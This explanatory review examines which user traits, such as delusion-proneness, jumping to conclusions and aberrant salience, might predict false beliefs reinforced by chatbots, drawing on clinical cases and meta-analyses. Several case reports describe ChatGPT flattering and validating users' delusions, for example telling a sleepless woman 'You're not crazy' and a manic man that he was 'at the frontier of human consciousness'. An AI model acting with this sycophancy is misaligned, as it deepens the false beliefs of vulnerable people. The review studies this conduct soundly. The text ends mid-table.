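# Which user cognitive traits predict susceptibility to chatbot-reinforced false beliefs

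## What are chatbot-reinforced false beliefs, and what would predicting them involve?

A chatbot-reinforced false belief is a false belief that a person holds more firmly, or elaborates further, because of conversation with a chatbot. A minor example is an inflated opinion of one's own business plan. The most serious examples are AI-associated delusions, which form, grow or persist during sustained chatbot use. The press calls these "AI psychosis", which Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues describe in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (2026) as a provisional label, not a formal diagnosis. Only a minority of users develop such delusions, and researchers want to predict which users will. Possible predictors come from clinical research on delusions, where psychologists have long measured the habits of thought that accompany them.

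*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient whose case shows how many factors such a prediction would have to consider. She was 26, worked in medicine, and had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, but no history of psychosis or mania. After a "36-hour sleep deficit" on call, she started using GPT-4o in ChatGPT and wondered whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find. Through a second sleepless night she typed in more and more about him. ChatGPT's replies included a warning that a "full consciousness download" was impossible, but also a long list of his traces online, talk of "digital resurrection tools", and the reassurance "You're not crazy." Hours later doctors admitted her to a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that she could communicate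 with her brother and that ChatGPT was testing her. Her delusions cleared with antipsychotic medication and she went home after seven days, but the delusions returned three months later.

### False beliefs, overvalued ideas and delusions

Her idea was at first close to an ordinary false belief. Software engineers leave many traces of themselves online, and someone who wrongly thinks one of them also left a talking replica can drop the idea when a search finds nothing.

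An overvalued idea affects a person more strongly. *Overvalued Ideas* (Dork, Dimenstein and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a psychologically intelligible belief that carries disproportionate emotional weight and dominates thought and behavior. The person feels that the belief is in keeping with who they are, and it is neither an obsession nor a delusion. The term would have fitted the woman if she had searched for months and neglected her work, for reasons that anyone who knew of her grief could understand. Her doctors instead recorded a delusion, which is a false belief that a person keeps despite evidence that it is untrue.

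Psychiatrists disagree about how to distinguish an overvalued idea from a delusion. Karl Jaspers, the German psychiatrist and philosopher, held that an overvalued idea can be understood as growing out of a person's moods and wishes, while a delusion cannot. Others place both on a single scale of insight that runs from doubt to total conviction. *Extreme Overvalued Beliefs* uses a social test, in which other people in a subculture share an overvalued idea but nobody shares a delusion. That test is hard to apply to chatbot users, because ChatGPT may constantly agree with a belief that no other person shares. A study of susceptibility therefore has to specify which kind of belief it is counting, since a trait that predicts who will overrate a business plan may not predict who will be hospitalized.

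### Psychosis and the continuum view

Psychosis is a serious loss of contact with reality whose main symptoms are delusions, hallucinations and disorganized thinking. Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* reports that the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin and his colleagues found clear delusions in 17 early reported chatbot cases, but no hallucinations or disordered thought. First-episode psychosis is the first time a person comes to psychiatric attention with psychotic symptoms.

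Milder forms of these symptoms are common among people who are not ill. *Psychotic-Like Experiences at the Healthy End of the Psychosis Continuum* cites estimates that about 7% of the population has such experiences. They pass in roughly 80% of those cases and precede a psychotic disorder in about 7%. The reported rate depends heavily on how researchers ask. In the survey in *Psychotic‐like experiences and associated factors in resident physicians*, 56.7% of Canadian doctors in training reported at least one such experience in three months, mostly mild suspicions such as feeling that people were dropping hints about them, but only 1.3% reached the screening cutoff for a psychotic disorder.

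Findings like these support the continuum view, which holds that delusion-like ideas vary by degree across the whole population, with clinical psychosis at the far end. Delusion-proneness is a person's position on that continuum, whether or not they are ill. Schizotypy is a broader, stable personality dimension that includes odd beliefs, unusual perceptions, disorganized thought and social withdrawal. *Functioning, symptom expression and risk along the psychosis continuum* (Butter, Shevlin and colleagues, 2023) found that, among 34,653 American adults, daily functioning was poorest in people with a diagnosed disorder and next poorest in those whose experiences distressed or impaired them.

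Experience can vary along a continuum without risk doing the same, though. *Auditory Verbal Hallucinations in Persons With and Without a Need for Care* reports robust evidence for a continuum of experience but thinner evidence for a single scale of risk. *Auditory verbal hallucinations and continuum models of psychosis*, a review of people who hear voices without being ill, raises the possibility of two hidden groups, one with a liability to psychosis and one without. This matters for prediction because if risk rises smoothly with delusion-proneness, a modest average relationship across all chatbot users is informative about each of them. If risk instead jumps at some threshold, the same average hides a small group in real danger among many people who are not at risk.

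### Sycophancy and the amplification spiral

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. It probably arises in training, because developers adjust the model toward replies that people rate highly, and people like agreement. Olisaeloka and colleagues cite research in which popular models validated users 50% more than humans did.

Sycophantic conversations can still contain sensible advice. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) examines the transcript of a man in his thirties who became manic after taking several drugs. ChatGPT urged him to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan, but when he asked whether he had created a parallel universe, it replied that he might be "at the frontier of human consciousness".

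Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, treat sycophancy as one of three ingredients in what they call an amplification spiral. The first is linguistic alignment, in which the chatbot's wording and sentence structure drift toward the user's own. The second is hyperpersonalized generation, in which the chatbot produces new material from the user's history and ideas; the list of the dead brother's online traces would be an example. The third is sycophancy, in which the chatbot approves of the user's ideas instead of challenging them. Each round gives the user something more elaborate to bring to the next, and the chatbot keeps discussing the subject after a friend would have tired of it. There is evidence for each ingredient separately, but nobody has yet shown that the three combine to produce delusions, and Augustin and colleagues offer the spiral as a hypothesis.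 They also call it "a model of process, not of individual or population risk". Millions of people talk to the same agreeable systems without becoming deluded, so explaining who does become deluded also requires an account of the user.

### Four roles for the chatbot

The computer scientist Matthew Flathers, the patient adviser Spencer Roux and the psychiatrist John Torous have proposed a typology of the parts that a chatbot can play in psychosis. Torous went through it in an interview, Harvard's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026):

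- As a catalyst, the chatbot sets off psychotic symptoms in someone who had no history of them and was not otherwise likely to fall ill.
- As an amplifier, it worsens symptoms or an illness already there. Torous imagines a patient who is managing well until a simulated romance keeps him awake all night and away from other people.
- As a coauthor, it helps to build a harmful story over many exchanges. In 2021 a British teenager broke into Windsor Castle intending to kill the Queen, and court records later showed that a chatbot had reinforced his claim to be an assassin.
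- As an object, it is what the delusion is about. A person developing schizophrenia may decide that the chatbot has supernatural powers, and would probably go on to develop the illness without it.

Torous thinks catalyst cases are very rare. Hospital records fit this view. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) classed 18 of 28 patients as amplifier cases and three as catalyst cases. But 17 of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, including at least seven of the amplifier cases. For those patients, someone had to judge from the notes that symptoms came before the chatbot, even though nobody had previously treated them for psychosis. The woman with the dead brother is also hard to classify. She looks like a catalyst case, but she had a stimulant prescription, had lost sleep and described herself as having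 a longstanding predisposition to "magical thinking".

The distinction still matters for the choice of traits, because Augustin and colleagues expect different vulnerabilities in the two groups. In amplifier cases, they point to thinking patterns seen in psychotic illness, such as deciding on little evidence and reading intentions into things. In catalyst cases, where the person was previously healthy, they point to confirmation bias (favoring information that fits what one already thinks), susceptibility to social influence, and the processes that draw people into conspiracy theories and cults. If they are right, a test developed on psychiatric patients could identify amplifier cases well but miss most catalyst cases. The proposal is reasonable but so far rests more on analogy than on data from chatbot users.

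### Traits, states and exposure

Traits, such as schizotypy and the woman's magical thinking, are stable over years, while states, such as sleeplessness, mania and intoxication, are temporary. Shah and Morrin's patient had no psychiatric history and no known family history of mental illness, and nothing in their account suggests that a personality questionnaire would have identified him as at risk a month earlier. But he had recently used psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, and had slept about five hours in six nights. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs a more likely cause of his psychosis than the chatbot.

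Temporary states can also affect people whatever their traits. *Experimental Sleep Deprivation Results in Diminished Perceptual Stability Independently of Psychosis Proneness* reports that sleep loss made perception less stable regardless of how delusion-prone the volunteers were. The laboratory experiment measured perception, not belief, but it is a reason not to assume that sleep loss puts only delusion-prone people at risk.

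The third element is exposure, which includes how much a person uses a chatbot and which model they use. Augustin and colleagues mention a 47-year-old man with no previous mental illness who reportedly used a chatbot for more than 300 hours. The woman in Pierre and colleagues' report found GPT-5 "much harder to manipulate" than GPT-4o. Shah and Morrin's patient later tried the same prompt on a different model, possibly another company's, and got the suggestion that he see a doctor.

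Hours of chatbot use are hard to interpret because illness can increase them. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man, already diagnosed with first-episode psychosis, who went from a few hours of gaming and social media to spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. Researchers who recorded only his hours of use and his delusions would find the two together and could easily mistake which came first.

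### Correlates, predictors, moderators and causes

A correlate is anything that varies with the outcome. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) surveyed young American adults and found a correlation of 0.40 between a psychosis-risk score and delusion-like experiences involving AI, such as the sense that AI "communicates things to me that only I can understand". Participants answered everything in a single survey, so the direction of any effect is unknown. Proneness to psychosis may lead people into delusion-like conversations with AI, the conversations may worsen psychotic symptoms, or another factor, such as loneliness, may contribute to both. The two scales also overlap in content, so part of the correlation may come from people reporting the same suspicion twice.

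A predictor has to come before the outcome it predicts. To test one, researchers could measure delusion-proneness in people who have never had a long chatbot conversation, then check a year later whether the high scorers more often hold new false beliefs. A predictor can be useful even if it doesn't explain the outcome. UCSF (2026) reports that psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, and scientists at Stanford plan to search patients' chat logs for signs that someone is in or near a crisis. A run of messages at four in the morning might be such a sign even if the messages themselves did no harm.

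A moderator changes the size of an effect. Suppose an experimenter assigns people at random to a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot and measures how far each person's confidence in a false claim moves:

change in belief = a + b·S + c·T + d·(S × T)

Here S is 1 for the sycophantic chatbot and 0 for the neutral one, and T is the person's trait score. Sycophancy adds b + d·T points of confidence. With invented values of b = 2 and d = 0.1, that is 4 points for someone with a trait score of 20 and 14 points for someone with a score of 120. When d is not zero, the trait is a moderator. If d is zero and c is large, high scorers still end up more convinced, but this happens with either chatbot, and making the chatbot less agreeable helps them no more than it helps anyone else. Many loose statements that some users are "more vulnerable" to sycophancy are claims about d supported only by evidence about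 c.

A cause is something that, if changed, would change the outcome. In the same experiment, a higher average rise in confidence among people given the sycophantic chatbot would show that sycophancy caused the difference, because people were assigned to chatbots at random. Single cases cannot establish cause. Karthik Sarma, one of the San Francisco psychiatrists, compares heavy chatbot use to a patient's frequent showers when becoming manic, which are a symptom of the mania and do not bring it on. Chatbot use could also be a symptom, or it could trigger psychosis, or it could hasten and worsen an illness that was coming anyway.

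Pierre and colleagues find support for more than one of these readings in one woman's case. They infer from her chat logs that ChatGPT helped her first delusions form. Her second set arose largely without its encouragement, after she had stopped her antipsychotic, restarted her stimulant and slept little while traveling. Augustin and colleagues conclude that no reported case has established causation.

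### Two questionnaires

Most research on delusion-proneness relies on self-report, and two questionnaires are most relevant here. Peters and colleagues (1999) introduced one of them, the Peters et al. Delusions Inventory (PDI), in *Measurement of delusional ideation in the normal population*. They based its questions on the themes of a standard psychiatric interview but softened the wording for healthy people. The current version has 21 yes-or-no questions, such as "Do you ever feel as if there is a conspiracy against you?" For each yes, respondents rate from 1 to 5 how distressing the idea is, how often they think about it and how firmly they believe it. The total score, which ranges from 0 to 336, is the sum of these ratings plus one point for each yes.

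A person with a high total has many delusion-like ideas, or holds some of them intensely, and is likely to score similarly a year later. That person is not necessarily deluded. On average, one adult in four said yes to any given item of the original version, although psychotic inpatients scored significantly higher. Very different answers can also produce the same total. Someone who says yes to 16 items and gives each the lowest ratings scores 64, and so does someone with four ideas that they believe absolutely, think about all the time and find very distressing. According to *The neurobiology of schizotypy*, distress separates harmless odd beliefs from clinical delusions better than the number of beliefs does, so the second person is more worrying.

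Buck and Maheux used a questionnaire with a different purpose, the Prodromal Questionnaire, Brief Version (PQ-B). It is named for the prodrome, the period of weaker symptoms and changed functioning that comes before schizophrenia and related disorders, typically between the late teens and the mid-twenties. Each of its 21 items covers one psychosis-like experience in the past month. Respondents who have had the experience rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they agree that it distressed them, and the ratings add up to a distress score of at most 105. Because the items cover a single month, a period of poor sleep or drug use could plausibly raise the score of someone who is not usually delusion-prone.

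Clinicians use the PQ-B to decide whom to interview, and only the interview can establish that a person is at clinical high risk. Buck and Maheux used a cutoff distress score of 20, which 28% of the young adults in their study reached. Most of that group are unlikely to be developing psychosis. *Screening of the college students at clinical high risk for psychosis* reports that, among Chinese outpatients, a slightly stricter cutoff of 24 identified 82.0% of those at clinical high risk but correctly ruled out only 46.8% of the rest.

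## Which habits of reasoning and perception go with delusions?

The PDI and the PQ-B record which unusual ideas and experiences a person has. Psychologists have also tried to measure how people form such ideas, often with neutral puzzles about colored beads or a girl who can't sleep. Because these puzzles are unrelated to patients' delusions, the answers can't simply repeat the symptom, as they can on a questionnaire. But Dudley, Taylor and colleagues (2015) acknowledge in *Psychosis, Delusions and the "Jumping to Conclusions" Reasoning Bias* that such a puzzle may reflect only a little of the reasoning behind a real delusion.

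Researchers usually express the results as Hedges's g, the gap between two groups' average scores measured in standard deviations. A g of 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. A medium gap is smaller than it may sound. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.5 means that a randomly chosen patient shows more of the bias than a randomly chosen healthy person about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

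### Jumping to conclusions

Jumping to conclusions means deciding on little evidence, and researchers usually test for it with the beads task. An experimenter shows the participant two jars, one holding 85 red beads and 15 blue ones and the other the reverse, and then hides them. The experimenter then presents beads one at a time, supposedly drawn at random from one of the jars but actually in a preset order. After each bead, the participant either says which jar the beads are coming from or asks for another bead. The main score is the number of beads drawn before a decision, and most researchers treat a decision after one or two beads as jumping to conclusions.

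It isn't obvious that someone who decides so early has made a mistake. Suppose the first two beads are red. The chance of that is 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225 if the jar is the mostly red one, and 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 if it is the mostly blue one. The jars were equally likely at the start, so:

probability of the mostly red jar = 0.7225 / (0.7225 + 0.0225) = 0.7225 / 0.745 ≈ 97%

A third red bead raises this only to 99.5%. Healthy people usually ask for more beads anyway, according to *Problems in measuring the JTC-bias in patients with psychotic disorders*, so the cautious majority's behavior on the easy version of the task is arguably what needs explaining.

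In a harder version, the jars hold 60 beads of one color and 40 of the other. Two red beads then give a 0.36 / 0.52, or 69%, chance that the jar is the mostly red one. Each bead multiplies the odds by only 1.5, against 5.7 in the easy version, so one color needs a lead of nine beads to match the certainty that two red beads give with 85:15 jars. *Jumping to conclusions, general intelligence, and psychosis liability* (Tripoli, Quattrone and colleagues, 2021) used a 60:40 sequence that began blue, red, red, blue, so anyone who stopped after two beads had seen one of each and was guessing. Even at its strongest, after 14 beads, the evidence favored one jar by only 92% to 8%. Whether it is reasonable to decide after two beads therefore depends on the color ratio and bead order a study uses.

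#### Patients

Across 33 studies with 1,935 participants, reviewed by Dudley and colleagues, people with psychosis needed on average 1.4 fewer beads than healthy people before deciding (g = 0.53). About 48% of patients decided after one or two beads, compared with 29% of healthy people. This hasty decision-making is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for psychosis, since about half of patients don't show it and many healthy people do. The individual studies were weak. In nearly all of them the experimenter could have known who was a patient, and 31 of the 33 had too few participants to reliably detect a medium-sized difference. But almost 90% of the studies found a difference in the same direction.

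It is less clear whether hasty decisions go with delusions in particular or with psychotic illness in general. When Dudley and colleagues compared patients with and without delusions, the difference in the number of beads drawn before deciding fell to 0.6 (g = 0.29). Among patients with delusions, severity was barely correlated with the number of beads drawn (r = −0.10, and the margin of error included zero).

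McLean, Mattiske and Balzan (2017) make a stronger case for a specific link in *Association of the jumping to conclusions and evidence integration biases with delusions in psychosis*. They sorted patients into narrower groups and found that people with schizophrenia but no current delusions were no hastier than healthy people, while people with delusions from another illness were as hasty as deluded people with schizophrenia. *Positive symptoms* (2022), an evidence summary from the Australian research institute NeuRA, lists their effect sizes (g) as 0.71 for deluded patients against healthy people, 0.12 for non-deluded patients against healthy people, and 0.33 for deluded against non-deluded patients. The 0.12 comes from only seven studies and could plausibly be as high as 0.41, so it doesn't show that the bias disappears when delusions do. The 0.33 comes from 20 studies with closely matching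 results and is better evidence that delusions go with some extra haste.

#### People without a psychotic illness

Most chatbot users have never had a psychotic illness, so it matters whether delusion-prone people in the general population are hasty too. Ross, McKay and colleagues (2015), in *Jumping to conclusions about the beads task?*, got the raw data from nearly every study that had given people both the beads task and the PDI. In 23 general-population samples totaling 1,754 people, those with higher PDI scores tended to make slightly fewer draws (r = −0.10). Delusion-proneness accounted for about 1% of the variation in how soon people decided. Ross and colleagues took this as provisional support for the continuum view.

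Even that small relationship is now doubtful. *Jumping to conclusions and delusional ideation* (2025) pooled 42 studies with 7,604 participants, nearly all from the general population, and found no meaningful relationship between haste and PDI scores, either overall or within any group. People with current delusions were still hastier than the general population. The review concludes that either the bias is unrelated to delusional ideas or the usual tests measure one or both badly.

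Smaller experiments show the same pattern. So and Kwok (2015), in *Jumping to Conclusions Style along the Continuum of Delusions*, tested 28 patients with delusions, 35 delusion-prone people and 32 people who were not delusion-prone. The patients were the hastiest, but the delusion-prone group was more cautious than the non-prone group on the 85:15 jars.

The main contrary result comes from Tripoli and colleagues, who found that among 1,294 healthy participants, each extra point on a questionnaire of psychotic-like experiences went with 1.7 fewer beads drawn, even after adjusting for IQ. Their 60:40 sequence may partly explain why their result differs, because stopping early on that sequence is reckless. But they used a single trial, and among their patients the number of beads drawn was unrelated to delusions.

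#### Intelligence, misunderstanding and reliability

Tripoli and colleagues also tested whether the bias is just a sign of lower general ability. Patients in their first episode of psychosis scored lower on IQ tests than healthy people, and people with lower IQ scores asked for fewer beads. In their statistical model, IQ accounted for 79% of the difference between the 817 patients and the healthy participants. They also combined each person's common genetic variants into two scores, one for schizophrenia risk and one for intelligence. Only the intelligence score predicted how many beads people asked for.

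The 79% is probably too high an estimate of intelligence's own contribution. The patients took the IQ test while ill, and psychosis can lower performance on almost any test, so part of the effect attributed to IQ may be due to illness. Even so, researchers who find that chatbots more easily persuade people who decide hastily will also need to measure general ability, to tell whether haste or general ability explains the result.

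Some participants also misunderstand the task, which can look like haste. Practice should reduce confusion, but Dudley and colleagues found a larger gap between patients and healthy people in studies with practice or repeated trials, so confusion is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Patients' odds of deciding after one or two beads were 6.7 times those of healthy people in those studies, and 3.0 times in studies without practice or repeated trials. Boredom and time pressure are harder to rule out. *The Effect of Situational Experiment Conditions on Hasty Decision Making* cites a review of 35 studies, only three of which clearly reported testing conditions, so readers often can't tell whether patients and healthy people took the task in comparable circumstances.

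A more basic problem is that the same person may score differently on another occasion. McLean, Mattiske and Balzan (2018) gave people the standard beads task repeatedly and found that it was neither reliable nor repeatable (*Towards a reliable repeated-measures beads task for assessing the jumping to conclusions bias*). In *Beads task vs box task*, 100 healthy people took the beads task and a simpler puzzle meant to measure the same habit, and their scores on the two did not correlate.

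An unreliable test hides real relationships. In standard test theory:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

If the beads task had a reliability of 0.3 and the questionnaire one of 0.8 (invented figures), a true correlation of −0.20 would be measured as about −0.10. The true correlation in the general population could therefore be stronger than the weak one measured.

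If delusion-prone people do draw fewer beads, a more reliable test should show it more clearly. McLean and his colleagues mixed the scored sequence with decoys, which made the results more repeatable and made participants more likely to believe that the beads were random. In this version, delusion-prone people asked for more beads than others did. *Jumping to conclusions in the less-delusion-prone?* (McLean, Balzan and Mattiske, 2020) replicated this result in a new sample. Noise weakens a correlation but doesn't systematically reverse it, so unreliability alone is a poor defense of the old finding. The number of beads a healthy chatbot user draws is therefore almost useless as a measure of delusion-proneness.

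### Bias against disconfirmatory evidence

The bias against disconfirmatory evidence is a failure to lower one's rating of an explanation when new facts count against it. It seems closer to what happens in a delusion than the beads task does, since a deluded person has usually encountered plenty of facts that contradict the belief.

The standard test presents a short story in three clues, and participants rate the same four explanations after each one. *The hyper-systemizing hypothesis* gives an example that begins "Jenny can't fall asleep". Two explanations are lures, which seem likely at first: she is nervous about an exam, or she is worried about her ill mother. The true explanation, that she is excited about Christmas morning, seems only possible at this stage. The fourth is absurd throughout. The second clue is that Jenny can't wait until it is finally morning, which fits poorly with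 dread of an exam. A third clue, about presents under a tree for example, would confirm the Christmas explanation. A participant with the bias keeps believing that Jenny is nervous about an exam despite the later clues.

Researchers first scored the test by how far ratings of the lures fell. They scored a separate bias against confirmatory evidence by how little ratings of the true explanation rose. Many now use a combined score, which *Psychedelic drug use and schizotypy in young adults* sets out:

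impairment = Absurd 1 + Absurd 2 + Absurd 3 + Lure A 3 + Lure B 3 − True 3

The numbers refer to the clue after which the participant gave the rating. Take three imaginary participants who rate Jenny's story from 0 to 10:

| Participant | Absurd, clues 1 to 3 | Lures, clue 3 | True, clue 3 | Impairment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revises well | 1, 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 9 | −5 |
| Clings to the lures | 2, 2, 2 | 6, 5 | 7 | 10 |
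| Clicks 5 every time | 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 5 | 20 |

Participants who don't read the task material get the worst score, because the score depends on how well they tell good explanations from bad ones. A person can therefore score badly through inattention or poor comprehension without being attached to any belief. *Relating latent factors of reasoning, affect, and cognition to the delusional experience* describes two precautions against this. Staff explained the task in person and stayed in the room, and the researchers calculated a second score for people who rate everything as plausible.

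In McLean, Mattiske and Balzan's 2017 meta-analysis, deluded patients showed more of the bias than healthy people (g = 0.56) and more than patients without current delusions (g = 0.31). Patients without current delusions still showed more of it than healthy people (g = 0.35), which suggests that it may be a lasting habit as well as a feature of the delusional state. Deluded patients also gave absurd explanations too much credit, which is called liberal acceptance, and they differed more from healthy people on this measure (g = 0.79). This makes the combined score harder to interpret, because three of its six terms are ratings of the absurd explanation. A patient can score high by finding absurd explanations plausible from the start, without resisting any new fact.

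These figures come from at most eight studies, and reviewers disagree about their quality. NeuRA rates the comparison between deluded and non-deluded patients as high-quality evidence. Samson, Livet and colleagues (2024) graded 16 meta-analyses in *Reasoning and interpretation cognitive biases related to psychotic characteristics* and rated the evidence on this bias as poor or poor to moderate, because samples were small and nobody had controlled for confounding factors. The lower grade looks fairer, because the range of plausible values for the 0.31 runs from 0.02 to 0.60, and IQ, which explained much of the beads result, could also explain part of this one.

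Interviews give stronger results, but the way many of them measure inflexibility is suspect. Samson and colleagues report a medium-to-large relationship between inflexible belief and how firmly patients hold their delusions. Many of the underlying studies measured inflexibility by asking patients whether they might be mistaken about the delusion itself, and a patient who is certain of it will say no. When researchers used stories like Jenny's instead, the relationship with conviction was only small to medium.

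Findings outside clinical samples are mixed. *Fast and slow thinking in distressing delusions* reports that students with high schizotypy showed the bias in some studies but not in others, and that scoring methods varied considerably. The length of the test also varies, from six stories to 24 or more. The bias also appears in people without delusions. *The hyper-systemizing hypothesis* mentions evidence that autistic people, and others with many autistic traits, are slow to lower their ratings of the lures, so a poor score alone can't identify someone at risk of psychosis.

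### Aberrant salience

Aberrant salience is the experience of neutral events as unusually significant or personally meaningful. For example, a train passenger might hear a stranger cough and feel that the cough is important, perhaps a signal. Someone who keeps having such experiences keeps needing to explain them, and a delusion can be the explanation.

Researchers usually measure aberrant salience with the Aberrant Salience Inventory, a yes-or-no questionnaire that asks, for example, whether trivial things sometimes suddenly seem important. In one laboratory task, the Salience Attribution Test, participants see a picture and then press a button as fast as they can to win money. The picture's color predicts whether money is available, but whether it shows an animal or a household object doesn't matter. If someone responds in 290 milliseconds after animals and 310 after objects (invented times),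 the 20-millisecond gap suggests that an irrelevant feature has caught their attention, though it could also mean that they haven't yet worked out the rule.

Questionnaire scores for aberrant salience have one of the strongest associations with psychotic-like experiences in this literature. Samson and colleagues classify the association in healthy people as very large, based on a single meta-analysis. They rate the quality of the evidence as moderate in their results but poor in their discussion. They found no meta-analysis of aberrant salience in people with psychotic disorders, despite more than 200 studies on the topic in a decade.

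The very large association is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the two questionnaires cover much the same experience. People who report on the PDI that things in magazines or on television have seemed to be written especially for them will probably also say yes to questions about hidden significance. Buck and Maheux's survey of AI users had the same weakness. A high score on the inventory may show that someone is already having delusion-like experiences without doing much to explain why.

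### Hypermentalizing and anthropomorphism

Hypermentalizing is attributing intentions to people or things beyond what the evidence supports. Researchers can measure it with silent cartoons of two triangles. In some cartoons the triangles act out a story, such as one coaxing the other out of a box, and in others they drift at random. A participant who says the big triangle is bullying the small one in a random cartoon is hypermentalizing. Questionnaires use everyday situations instead. The Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire describes events such as a passer-by bumping into you and asks whether the person meant it.

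Augustin, Pollak and Morrin connect the habit to delusions partly through brain imaging of people with paranoia, which Augustin and colleagues interpret as evidence of an overactive detector of intentions. The closest pooled effect sizes are for a related tendency, wrongly blaming other people for bad events. Across 27 studies summarized by NeuRA, people with persecutory delusions did this more than healthy people (g = 0.48), and across 11 studies they did it more than psychotic patients without persecutory delusions (g = 0.40). Among patients, though, blaming others correlated only weakly with how paranoid they were (r = 0.18).

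Blame is an imperfect measure of hypermentalizing, because people can hold a driver responsible for an accident without thinking he intended it. The results also depend on the questionnaire. Samson and colleagues studied a related bias, the tendency to take credit for success and attribute failure to outside causes. People with persecutory delusions differed little or not at all from healthy people on one of the most widely used questionnaires, but differed greatly on some less common measures. In healthy people, hostile interpretations of ambiguous situations were associated with psychotic-like experiences such as suspicion, but estimates ranged from small to very large and the evidence was weak. A finding that chatbot users "hypermentalize" would therefore mean little unless readers knew which test was used.

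Some people with schizophrenia have the opposite difficulty and miss real intentions. In *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"*, Hudon and Stip (2025) suggest that either difficulty could lead a person to project feelings or motives onto a chatbot, which then answers in a way that seems to confirm them. They offer this as a possible pathway for others to test and make no causal claims. If they are right, risk may not rise steadily with hypermentalizing scores, because people at both ends of the scale might be affected.

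Seeing a mind in a machine is a form of anthropomorphism, which means attributing human characteristics to nonhuman things. People differ in how readily they do this. On the Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire, they rate, among other things, how far the wind has intentions and how far a robot has consciousness. Someone who gives high ratings to both might also be quick to think that a chatbot cares about them. That is still far from a delusion, because a person can believe that a chatbot has feelings without thinking that it has chosen them for a mission.

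The chatbot's design also affects how much users anthropomorphize it, whatever their disposition. Augustin and colleagues note that anthropomorphism depends partly on output that suggests inner states or experiences, and on polite or casual conversation. Hudon and Stip cite research in which users of the mental-health chatbots Woebot and Wysa often said they felt understood and had company. If ordinary users commonly talk this way, screening for people who describe a chatbot in human terms will flag many who are in no danger. It might be more useful to compare how the same person describes a plain-spoken chatbot and an effusive one, which would separate the user's own tendency from the effect of the design.

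### Analytic thinking, need for cognition and open-mindedness

Thinking styles are broader than the habits described so far and concern how willing people are to think carefully. Researchers developed the measures mostly outside psychiatry. Analytic thinking is the readiness to check an intuitive answer before accepting it. In a well-known test question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. The intuitive answer is ten cents, but the correct answer is five. Need for cognition is the enjoyment of effortful thought, and actively open-minded thinking is the willingness to look for evidence against one's own view. Both are measured with questionnaires in which people rate how much they agree with statements about how they think.

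Hasty decisions in the beads task may partly reflect a lack of analytic thinking, the habit of stopping to check a first answer. Ross, Pennycook and colleagues (2016) gave the task to the largest sample published up to that time and reported the result in their title, *Analytic cognitive style, not delusional ideation, predicts data gathering*. This fits Tripoli and colleagues' finding about IQ, because the questions used to measure analytic thinking, such as the one about the bat and ball, also depend on general ability and skill with numbers.

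Delusion-prone people also seem to be more credulous about claims unrelated to their own unusual ideas. In 2019 the psychologist Michael Bronstein and colleagues reported two online studies in which a total of more than 900 participants judged true and false news headlines. Delusion-prone participants believed more of the false headlines but no more of the true ones. They also tended to think less analytically and less open-mindedly, and analytic thinking partly explained the difference in belief. This is probably the most relevant of the findings in healthy people, because a false headline, like a chatbot's mistaken reply, is a claim that comes from outside the person. But the participants rated each headline only once, whereas a user can argue about a claim for weeks with a chatbot that adjusts its replies to them.

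Less careful thinking also goes with other kinds of error, as the title of *The tendency to stop collecting information is linked to illusions of causality* indicates. An illusion of causality is the impression that one thing causes another when the two are unrelated, for example, that a useless remedy caused a recovery. These illusions don't involve psychosis, and most people have them sometimes.

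Conspiracy beliefs resemble persecutory delusions in that both involve hidden enemies, but they usually differ in whom the plot is against. The PDI item is about a conspiracy "against you", while a conspiracy theory normally concerns the public and has many other believers. *The hyper-systemizing hypothesis* studies conspiracy belief and resistance to contrary evidence in both clinical and general populations, and relates them to systemizing, the drive to find the rules behind things. If the same thinking style contributes to conspiracy belief and delusion-proneness, measuring it might help identify the catalyst cases that psychiatric tests are likely to miss. It would also flag a great many people who believe in a conspiracy but are otherwise well.

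But careful thought doesn't always protect people, because someone who enjoys hard thinking can use it to defend a mistake. Hudon and Stip mention a Canadian man who became convinced, after repeated validation from ChatGPT, that he had discovered a revolutionary mathematical theory, and who kept believing it despite outside evidence against it. It is hard to imagine this happening to someone who doesn't enjoy effortful thought. Need for cognition could plausibly reduce belief in a careless headline but increase the hours a person spends developing a theory with a chatbot. A study that measured only the average effect might then find no effect.

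### How the markers compare

Almost all of this evidence comes from testing people once, so it can't show whether a habit of thought came before the delusions. Dudley and colleagues knew of no study that had followed healthy people who jump to conclusions over time. Studies of patients have had mixed results on whether jumping to conclusions predicts later symptoms. Evidence from therapy is also ambiguous. Samson and colleagues report that training designed to correct the biases improves psychotic symptoms more than it changes the biases. Either the tests are too crude to detect the change in the biases, or the training works in some other way.

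The table summarizes the evidence on each marker. "Specificity" means how strongly the marker is associated with delusions in particular, rather than with psychotic illness in general, low ability or ordinary error.

| Marker | Strength of link in patients | Specificity to delusions | Reliability of the measure | Link outside clinical samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumping to conclusions | Medium (g = 0.53 for psychosis, 0.71 for schizophrenia with delusions) | Partial: g = 0.33 between deluded and other patients, and much of the patient difference may reflect IQ | Poor for the standard beads task, better with decoy sequences | Close to zero in the largest review, and reversed in some experiments |
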